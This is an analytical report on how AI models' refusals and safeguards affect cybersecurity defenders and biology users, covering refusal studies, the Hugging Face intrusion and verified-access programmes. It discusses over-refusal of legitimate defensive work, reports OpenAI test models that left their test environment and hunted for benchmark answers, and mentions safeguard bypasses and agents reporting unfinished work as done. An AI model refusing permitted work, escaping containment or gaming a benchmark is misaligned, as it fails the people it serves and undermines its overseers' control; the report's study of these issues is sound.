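Whether a model's weights were public did not determine its rank. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models ranked near the bottom. With only four closed models in the sample, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate difference between open-weight and closed models. It also did not compare the same weights in hosted and self-hosted form.

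Removing a model's refusals made a much clearer difference. Two open-weight models modified this way complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The average refusal rate across all 27 models was 57%, but without these two it would be about 61%, if every model received the same number of prompts.

A stated purpose mattered here as well. When Tech Against Terrorism presented an identical request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%, though most requests presented this way still failed. CAISI's cyber results suggested a similar effect, but its two cyber tests also differed in format. The Tech Against Terrorism result is better evidence that the purpose itself changes the outcome, because the technical content stayed the same.

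The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons. Tech Against Terrorism urges developers to extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats.

### Why the subject changes what a refusal is worth

A person can test an answer about security almost immediately. An agent that writes a faulty exploit can run it, read the error and try again. Someone who gets instructions for growing a pathogen needs materials, equipment and lab skills, and may wait days to find out that a step failed. The model cannot observe the culture, so it may not be able to explain the failure either. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological weapons, because of the practical barriers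 to producing them.

Hong and colleagues measured part of this barrier in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial could have missed a smaller effect, and the result may not hold for people with laboratory training. Still, it suggests that getting answers from a model was not enough, at that time, to turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

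Models have improved considerably since then. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, excluding questions it refused, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats that model as reaching the company's threshold for existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons, which is lower than its threshold for novel ones. The trial's result could therefore be out of date, but neither a test score nor a company's threshold can show this, because neither measures what a novice can do in a lab.

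Ordinary users can get more refusals when a model is more capable. The notice that Constantinides received said that Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards because it is more capable, which probably explains why it refused a question that Opus 5 had answered.

Fewer legitimate users also need the dangerous detail in biology than in security. An incident responder may have to analyse attacks daily, while most biologists never need to know how to make a pathogen spread more easily. In principle, a developer could refuse the most hazardous biology requests and inconvenience few people, whereas the same approach in security would affect a large part of the profession. The harm from a mistake may also be greater in biology, since a software company can often issue a patch within days but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Both considerations favour stricter refusal in biology, provided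 it is limited to the most hazardous requests. The results on routine tasks suggest that hosted services have often failed to keep to that limit.

Some biology work is more like security work because it happens entirely on a computer. An agent can design a protein, score the design with other software and revise it within minutes, much as it would debug an exploit. Anthropic's service seems to distinguish between kinds of computer work. On prompts about pathogens in the middle tier of risk, it refused 35% of the requests for data-analysis scripts and all of the requests for protein design. Even with a good design, somebody still has to make the protein in a laboratory.

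## What do refusals cost people who defend computer systems?

Refusals slow defenders down, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of the delay. Researchers have measured how often models refuse defensive work, and whether a model with its refusals removed does that work any better. The best-documented refusal during an emergency happened at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, hosted models would not help its staff investigate a break-in.

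### Requests from a student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI analysed 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Each exchange was one request and one response, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers treated every refusal as a mistake because the contest permits the students' work.

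| Requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| About system hardening | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |
| With / without attack vocabulary | 30.5% / 11.2% |
| With / without a claim of authorisation | 21.8% / 11.6% |

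System hardening means fixing weaknesses before an attack, such as by tightening a server's settings. Its place at the top of the list is odd, since attackers have little use for it. Attack vocabulary here means any of eleven words, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". A claim of authorisation could be as clear as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side, or as vague as "our network".

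All three models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a defender would be refused today. The counts are also unreliable, because Campbell and colleagues used a program that searched each response for set phrases and counted a single match as a refusal. The phrases included "I can't help", which does signal a refusal, but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which would appear in many good answers about malware. The program may well have counted some thorough analyses of suspicious files as refusals. That would inflate the figures for malware analysis and attack vocabulary more than the rest, because answers to those requests tend to discuss harm.

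To check the program, three of the researchers read 200 responses. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, but a majority of the readers judged only 35% to be refusals. The program and the readers agreed on 80% of the sample, so about 35 of the 100 marked responses were not refusals and about five of the 100 unmarked ones were. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't quite follow, because the sample had a much larger share of marked responses than the full set, where the program marked only 12.2%.

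If those error rates hold for the full set, the true overall refusal rate is 0.122 × 0.65 + 0.878 × 0.05 ≈ 0.12, almost exactly the published figure. The refusals the program missed among the many unmarked responses roughly offset its false alarms. Five cases are too few for a precise correction, but an overall rate near 12% looks plausible. The rates for individual tasks are much less certain.

It is also unclear whether every model received the same requests. Campbell and colleagues refer to identical defensive contexts, which could mean the same requests or only the same contest. The overall rate is close to 12.1%, the plain average of the three models' rates, so each model probably handled about a third of the 2,390 exchanges. If the models received different requests, part of the gap between Claude and Llama could come from what the students asked.

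Surprisingly, models refused more often when students said they had permission. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when their request sounded bad, which could explain part of the difference. Campbell and colleagues therefore had the requests reworded without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The rewording could have changed other things too. In their example, the student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network "to train our cyber athletes", and the new version ended with "to enhance our skills". As this example shows, some requests were for attack tools, which a cautious model might reasonably decline even if the contest allowed them.

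This result is based on few requests. The published rates imply that only about 140 requests claimed authorisation and that the rewording avoided about eleven refusals. The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but there were only about ten of these.

Attack vocabulary cannot explain most of the refusals either, because nearly nine in ten of the refused requests contained none of the eleven words. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from the vocabulary and authorisation labels alone, they scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning scored 0.83, which fits the earlier account of refusal training. A defender therefore can't avoid refusals just by keeping a few words out of the prompt.

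A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues are more worried about AI agents that work without supervision. An agent might have to respond to an incident, analyse the malware it finds and then harden the system. At the published rates, and if refusals at each step were independent, it would get through all three steps without a refusal only about 30% of the time (0.811 × 0.657 × 0.562). An agent that meets a refusal might still report the job as finished and leave the system exposed.

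The competition could have shown how much refusals hurt teams' performance, because every team received a score. Campbell and colleagues describe correlating each team's refusal rate with its score, but they do not report the result.

### Do models that refuse less do better work?

A refusal harms a defender only to the extent that the missing answer would have been useful. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined this by comparing two open-weight models, a Gemma and a Qwen, with copies that other people had published with the refusals removed. Each pair ran on local machines with the same prompts and settings and no filters, so the differences come from the weights. Removing refusals may alter other things about a model, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate their effect.

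In the hardest test, the two Gemma models were asked to repair 59 known flaws in Java programs. Each request came in three wordings, making 177 tasks per model: an ordinary code review, a review described as authorised, and a review phrased in professional security terms.

| Stage reached | Original Gemma | Modified Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch applies to the program | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
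| Patched program compiles | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Known attack no longer works | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| All tests pass | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

A response counts as a usable patch if software can recognise it as a patch. A model could fail to produce one by refusing or by formatting its answer incorrectly, so the first row does not give a refusal rate.

The modified copy produced six complete repairs and the original produced two. Most of the difference came from the modified copy answering more often. It gave 2.3 times as many usable patches, and each was 1.3 times as likely to pass every test (5.0% against 3.8%). Even that small gain in quality is doubtful with so few complete repairs. If the two models were equally good overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The evidence for better patches is a little stronger at the compiling stage, where 48%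 of the modified copy's usable patches got that far, compared with 30% of the original's.

Defenders also have to check the extra answers. The modified copy supplied 67 more usable patches than the original but only four more complete repairs. A team with good automated tests could discard the failures with little effort, but a team that reviews patches by hand might spend more time on the failures than the four extra repairs would save.

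The wording of the request made a large difference to the original model. It produced 32 usable patches for the 59 flaws when asked for an ordinary code review, 13 when the request mentioned authorisation, and 8 when the request used security terms. The modified copy produced 40 with the ordinary wording and averaged 40 with the other two. Since the code and the task stayed the same, this is better evidence than the student competition that a defender's professional language can reduce the help a model gives.

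Removing the refusals may not help at all when the request uses ordinary wording. Li and colleagues repeated the ordinary-wording part of the test on 71 flaws in Python programs and 65 in C and C++ programs. The original model repaired six of the Python flaws and seven of the C and C++ flaws, while the modified copy repaired five and four. Including the Java results, the original repaired 15 of 195 flaws and the modified copy repaired 10. These differences could also be due to chance, but they give defenders little reason to prefer the modified copy if they can phrase the job as routine code review.

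Both the original and modified models did badly when asked to point to the faulty lines in a program. Line-level F1 measures this by combining the share of a model's chosen lines that are faulty with the share of the faulty lines that it finds. The original Qwen scored 2.08% and its modified copy 3.91%, while the original Gemma scored 3.84% and its modified copy 4.00%. Modified Qwen's first choice was a faulty line in 6.95% of cases, up from 4.10% for the original, so it was still wrong more than 90% of the time.

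Refusals explain little of this poor performance. In a related set of tests, Gemma gave a usable answer about 97% of the time with or without its refusals. Wording could also change an answer without causing a refusal. When Li and colleagues asked the original Gemma to name the type of weakness in a piece of code, adding security terms to the request changed its answer in 28% to 33% of cases, and the modified copy changed its answer about as often. Defenders can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they can't tell from an answer whether different wording would have changed it.

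These were mid-sized models, compressed to about four bits per weight, and much weaker than the best hosted ones. A larger share of a stronger model's answers would presumably be working repairs, so its refusals would deprive defenders of more repairs.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from the language models it uses to sort security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff ran into trouble when they tried to work out what the intruder had done. They wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

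Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models through commercial APIs. The work required sending large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes the blocked work as malware analysis and incident-response analysis, two of the categories with high refusal rates in the student competition. Hugging Face then completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

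Self-hosting also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials that the logs referred to, on the company's own systems. A security team might well want a local model for this reason even if hosted models never refused.

#### Which models refused?

Hugging Face's first report, from 16 July, does not name the models. Hugging Face published a longer one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, this second report names Claude Opus and Fable and criticizes their safeguards for not distinguishing between taking an exploit apart and launching one. The Batch newsletter's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the same two models.

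Both come from Anthropic, although the first report refers to "providers" in the plural. Hugging Face may have tried other companies' models as well, or reached Claude through more than one service. It says that providers' safeguards blocked requests, which sounds more like classifiers than like a model declining, but this is not certain.

#### How much time did the refusals cost?

Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, states that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but neither it nor Hugging Face says by how much. Hugging Face shut the intruder out on 13 July, and the report it published on 16 July already describes the finished log analysis. The blocked attempts, the switch and the analysis must therefore all have fitted into a few days.

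The analysis took hours, while Hugging Face says such work would usually take days. The refusals could therefore have delayed the company by days if it had had no other model to use. Because it could switch to GLM-5.2, it lost the time spent on failed attempts and on getting that model running. Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to switch, since hosting open-weight models is its business.

The refusals probably slowed the team's understanding of the attack more than its efforts to stop it, because the alert system had already worked and the log analysis came later. Understanding an attack is still urgent, since a company that does not know which credentials an intruder took cannot be sure it has replaced the right ones. The refusals were only one of several difficulties. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, reports in an article for the training organisation SANS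 that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Rebuilding was safer than trying to tell the intruder's leftover test code apart from malicious software, which it closely resembled.

#### How did the providers respond?

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the intruder had been its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking ability, and for the test it had reduced their refusals of cyber requests and switched off its usual classifiers. The models left the test environment and searched for the benchmark's answers at Hugging Face. OpenAI also said it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, a form of verified access for defenders. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint about Claude.

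When Hugging Face wrote its first report, it did not know whether the intruder was a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. It was neither, because the developer had lowered the safeguards itself for a test. The hosted models that Hugging Face tried still had their safeguards in place. The incident therefore shows how refusals can obstruct a defender, but it is not evidence of whether they would have stopped a criminal using the public version of either model.

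Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. His argument accounts only for the safeguards' effect on defenders. A model that analyses exploit code for an incident responder without objection may do the same for an attacker.

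Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an incident a company needs tools that will examine malicious code and a provider that won't flag its account. Being flagged could be worse than a refusal, because if the account were suspended, the team would lose access to the model for all its work, not just the suspicious part. Delangue does not report that this happened. He has a commercial interest because his business depends on open models, and he has opposed policies that would restrict them.

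His company's report takes a more cautious position than either man does. It describes the experience as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. Lee gives the same advice and adds that a procedure for requesting exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

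### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Defenders had complained about hosted safeguards a month before the break-in. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had previously offered the model's abilities to about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the safeguards either blocked tasks related to cybersecurity or sent them to a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the safeguards' classifiers partly on attacks that its own automated testers generated.

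TechCrunch reported the next day that cybersecurity researchers were unhappy with the restrictions. Li and colleagues, who cite its coverage, describe broad refusals of harmless work, including reading security material and writing defensive code. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news report from the same month, collects complaints from developers and from Reddit. Some of them, as the headline suggests, concerned requests unrelated to security. Such complaints show that a problem existed but not how common it was, because people whose requests went through had no reason to post about them.

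According to the same news report, Anthropic also reduced, without telling users, the model's effectiveness for some work on developing rival AI models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic did tell users when one of the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model moved their request to Opus. The hidden restriction was not aimed at security work. If a similar restriction were, a responder might act on a deliberately weakened answer instead of switching to another model, as they could after a visible refusal.

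Three days after the release, the US government used export controls to stop distribution of Fable 5 for the opposite reason, that it refused too little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Defenders want such a model largely for finding vulnerabilities, so a safeguard strict enough to satisfy the government would have given them more to complain about.

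Anthropic later found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, a defender whose request Anthropic had moved from Fable to Opus 4.8 would have lost little on those vulnerabilities. The defender would lose more on work that only Fable can do, which is presumably why people wanted Fable.

Later in the summer, the AI researcher Andrew Ng described a similar problem outside any emergency. According to *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, his team asked Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, its own open-source project. One stopped work early, and the other tried to continue with a less capable model. Reviewing one's own code before attackers find the flaws is among the most clearly defensive jobs in security. But anyone can download an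 open-source project's code, so neither service could tell from the code alone that the request came from its owners.

### What running a model in-house takes

Cisco Talos calls the burden of such refusals on defenders a "safety penalty". It says that safeguards on hosted models grow stricter as the models get better at cyber work, and that an analyst has to go back to doing the job by hand after each refusal. Defenders used to accept this because hosted models were much more capable than open-weight ones. Talos argues that they now get little in return for accepting the restrictions, because open-weight models have closed most of the gap.

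GLM-5.2 lags the best hosted models by a few months. That may not matter to a team reading logs and decoding scripts, but it might to one trying to find flaws before an attacker with a newer model does. Talos also overstates its case when it calls GLM-5.2 unconstrained, since it refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests. The model could still refuse a defender who pastes in an attacker's words.

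The hardware is the most obvious expense. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters (Callahan, 2026, *Hugging Face's AI Security Team Couldn't Use AI*). At eight bits each, the weights alone fill 744 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face used a version compressed to about four bits, which needs at least 372 gigabytes, plus working space for the text under analysis. The compressed weights alone require five data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes each. A reader who commented on Hugging Face's report thought that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would be enough and would not be very expensive. The model would fit in their memory, at 128 gigabytes per machine, but it would run much more slowly than on a data-centre server, which matters when there are 17,000 log entries to analyse.

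Talos warns that buying GPUs can take months, so a company cannot wait until an attack begins to buy them. It also points out that most security teams lack the specialist skills needed to run a model well. Somebody has to install the serving software, keep it secure and updated, and check that compression has not damaged the model's answers. Hugging Face already employed people who could do this work.

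A small team could choose a smaller model. Another reader asked Hugging Face whether Qwen 3.6 27B would be good enough to analyse an attack like this one. At four bits, its weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single good gaming card. Li and colleagues tested the same model on finding flaws in code, and the line it chose first was faulty in only 4.10% of cases. Reading logs may be easier, so the result doesn't settle the reader's question, but it suggests that the models a small team can most easily run may answer readily but help little.

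Suppose a team sends 50 security requests a week to a hosted model, which refuses 12% of them, and each refusal leads to 15 minutes of rewording or manual work. The team loses an hour and a half a week. Few managers would buy a server and hire a specialist to save that much time. But in an emergency, the team may need hundreds of answers in a day, and the service may refuse nearly all of them, as happened at Hugging Face. The value of self-hosting as insurance depends on how often the team expects a serious incident and how badly it would cope without a model.

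A team can get some of this protection for less money by renting managed capacity from companies such as Baseten or Together AI and running a model of its choice. It does not have to buy hardware, and the host does not necessarily add its own filters. But Talos notes that dedicated capacity is often scarce, and that moving to shared machines can bring back the filters and the worries about confidential data. Renting would also send the attack logs outside the team's own systems, so the team would lose the second advantage that Hugging Face had.

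Talos also describes a hybrid in which a gateway sends every request to a hosted model first and passes any that are refused to a smaller model that the team controls. The gateway has to detect refusals, and Campbell and colleagues' program shows that searching for phrases is unreliable. Detection can be more reliable if the hosted service labels refusals, as Anthropic's API does. Talos does not mention that every suspicious request still reaches the hosted service, so sensitive data leaves the team's own systems and the provider may still flag the account. A team could avoid both problems by sending malware and attack logs straight to the local model and using the hosted one for everything else.

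Talos's most speculative proposal is that companies in the same industry jointly pay for a shared model and set its rules. Many already share information about threats through industry groups. They would have to agree on who may ask the model for what, and if an attack hit the whole industry, they would all need the same machines at once.

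## Can a hosted service tell a defender from an attacker?

A hosted service often can't tell a defender from an attacker from the request alone, because both may ask for the same thing. The service can choose how suspicious a request must look before blocking it, and it can block less for users who prove who they are. OpenAI and Anthropic do both. On a set of advanced offensive requests, OpenAI found that verification removed nearly all refusals for organisations using a specially trained model, but almost none under the tier that individuals can join.

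### The safety margin

If a provider lowers its classifier's threshold, the service misses fewer attacks but blocks more defenders. Only a better classifier can reduce one of these errors without increasing the other.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably benign requests that its cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block. The margin catches harmful requests that look almost innocent and limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only one narrow kind of request past the classifier, and if the margin is wide, those requests will probably be harmless.

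Anthropic made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. According to Anthropic, the bypass that Amazon researchers found in June 2026 only unlocked routine defensive work that the safeguards had blocked out of caution. The company had an interest in playing the bypass down, but its finding that weaker models could reproduce the results supports its account. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that this would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

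A provider can also narrow the margin after launch. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change that lets through many more benign biology requests than at launch.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards moved the user to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. That average doesn't show how often the safeguards affect people who work in a guarded subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the safeguards must have stopped roughly 40% of the questions.

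On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the published pass rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.8% on those Fable handled itself. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, but a user who gets the weaker model probably gets somewhat worse work.

### False blocks and computing cost

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers to resist jailbreaks. According to its *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased the computing power required by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

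*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and needs one-fortieth as much computation as a baseline that examines each request and answer together. Part of the saving comes from linear probes, simple calculations on numbers that the model already produces. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, no attack drew out detailed answers to all eight of the test's target questions. The system needs so little computation that a provider could practically check every message in an agent's long task.

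These figures do not come from a cybersecurity classifier, and refusing 0.05% of all traffic could still heavily burden a few users. If 1% of traffic concerned the guarded subject and all the refusals were in that 1%, the service would refuse 5% of requests on that subject. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a false-block rate for ordinary defensive security work.

### Why most blocks fall on legitimate users

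Even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 99,900. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

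The provider could respond to the five missed attacks by widening the safety margin. Suppose the classifier then catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 6% of legitimate ones. It would stop four more malicious requests and block 3,996 more legitimate ones, or about 1,000 for each extra attack stopped. That may be worthwhile to prevent an attack that would shut down a hospital, but not one that would deface a personal website.

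Verifying users is another way to reduce wrongful blocks. Suppose verified users send 60% of legitimate requests and have 0.2% of them wrongly blocked, while everyone else still has 2% wrongly blocked.

| Invented scenario | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocks on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 95 of 100 | 1,998 | 95% |
| Wider safety margin | 99 of 100 | 5,994 | 98% |
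| Fewer blocks for verified users | 95 of 100 | 919 | 91% |

If no attacker gets verified, wrongful blocks fall from 1,998 to about 919, and the service stops as many attacks as before.

Unverified defenders gain nothing in this example and could end up worse off. Once 60% of the legitimate requests come from verified users, the 100 malicious requests are mixed with about 40,000 legitimate ones instead of 100,000. A request from an unverified user is then 2.5 times as likely to be malicious as before, which gives the provider a reason to set a stricter threshold for those users.

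### Stated purpose

The simplest signal is what users say they are doing, but attackers can easily lie. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compared two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that might hold passwords, download them and clear the logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other because the opening words differed.

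Explaining their purpose may not help honest defenders either, since students in the cyber defence competition were refused more often when they claimed authorisation. An openly malicious purpose is still useful evidence, and Anthropic prohibits requests that state one, even from verified users.

### Content

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring its stated purpose. Security experts wrote and labelled prompts, then looked for pairs that seemed similar but deserved different decisions. They settled on five dimensions that separated such pairs.

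The table applies them to the incident responder's questions about an unfamiliar script. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from Linder and colleagues.

| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest to highest rating | Responder's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack's work the model would do | Almost none to near-full automation | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | Expected harm if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic | Low |
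| Technical complexity | Expertise shown in a correct answer | Non-expert to expert with over ten years' experience | Practitioner, with three to ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders make such requests | Extremely rare to extremely common | Quite common |

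An attacker who already has the script would learn little from an explanation of it. A defender could use the explanation to find other infected machines, so the defensive benefit is higher than the offensive risk.

The first three dimensions help estimate what an answer is worth to an attacker. Contribution and complexity indicate how much the answer raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and risk indicates how much harm a successful attack would do. For defenders, the estimate combines the benefit of one answer with how often people need it. Complexity matters for defenders too, since an expert answer helps an inexperienced defender as well as an inexperienced attacker.

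The framework doesn't set a threshold. The strictest of Linder and colleagues' sample policies allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. That policy would allow the responder's question. If the responder also asked for a working exploit to check that a patch had fixed the vulnerability, the contribution would rise to "meaningful" and the risk would probably rise too. The policy might then block the request, even though its purpose was still defensive.

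Judging content this way allows finer distinctions than a list of forbidden techniques. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for a way to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco Meraki network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in one category. Under the framework, the Windows request has lower risk, needs less expertise and is more common among legitimate users, so a service could answer it and refuse the other.

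It is unclear how well the framework would work at scale. Experts assigned the labels by hand and sometimes disagreed, and Linder and colleagues did not measure whether a service using the framework would refuse fewer defenders. The framework also judges each prompt separately, so an attacker can split a harmful job into requests that each look minor. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* cites GTG-1002, a real attack campaign, as an example of this weakness.

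A request's danger also depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models would miss, but allows it to find flaws those models could also find. So a request that is blocked today could later be allowed as other models improve.

If an attacker and a defender send the same text, a method that reads only the text can't tell them apart. Anthropic accepts this for exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), where it says what matters is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

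### Two programmes for verified users

OpenAI began piloting verified access in February 2026, when it published *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In August it reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were then facing high refusal rates across leading models. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October.

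| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
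| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and developing exploits or other attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

What a user gets depends on the model as well as the tier. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users keep the standard safeguards and only Red reduces refusals. An individual defender therefore can't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models. Even organisations with Red need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

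Anthropic's programme covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. Verified users who want Fable's level of ability can use Mythos instead. At release, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards.

Both companies check identity and ask organisations to describe their security work. For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence that offensive testing is the applicant's real work. An established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A company's own testing team must show proof of its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

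Anthropic prohibits some work in every tier, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a verified malware analyst gets no extra help with biology. OpenAI forbids verified users from testing systems without permission and warns that its safeguards may still block some requests.

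Anthropic generally requires data retention to monitor how verified users behave. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with zero data retention, so Anthropic does not keep their requests and answers. OpenAI requires a separate application for zero data retention, so approval for Daybreak does not include it.

### Refusals before and after verification

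OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports one measurement of how much access tiers change refusals. OpenAI gave models a private set of advanced requests, including bypassing logins, gaining higher privileges on a system and combining several exploits into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
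| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI says Blue removes the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it made almost no difference to these requests, so the model's own training must account for nearly all of the refusals. In the earlier formula, m is about 0.98, and the safeguards withhold only about a quarter of the few answers the model would give (1 − 0.015/0.020).

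This contrasts with OpenAI's results on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitBench. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed both Cyber models within the standard limit of 300 turns, so it evidently does not refuse all exploit development. It may be more willing when the work is presented as a technical exercise than when a user asks outright for an attack tool.

The large increase under Red comes partly from verification and partly from a different model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, so anyone with access to it would get most of these answers, verified or not. The test counts completed requests without measuring whether the answers worked, and OpenAI chose the requests for a product it was launching.

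For ordinary defensive work, the only evidence is examples. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw, to check that a fix works. GPT-5.5 refuses by default but writes and tests the exploit if the user is verified. When the user asks to run it against a live website, GPT-5.5 refuses even if the user is verified, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that newly approved organisations ask for the same demonstration exploit to check that their access works.

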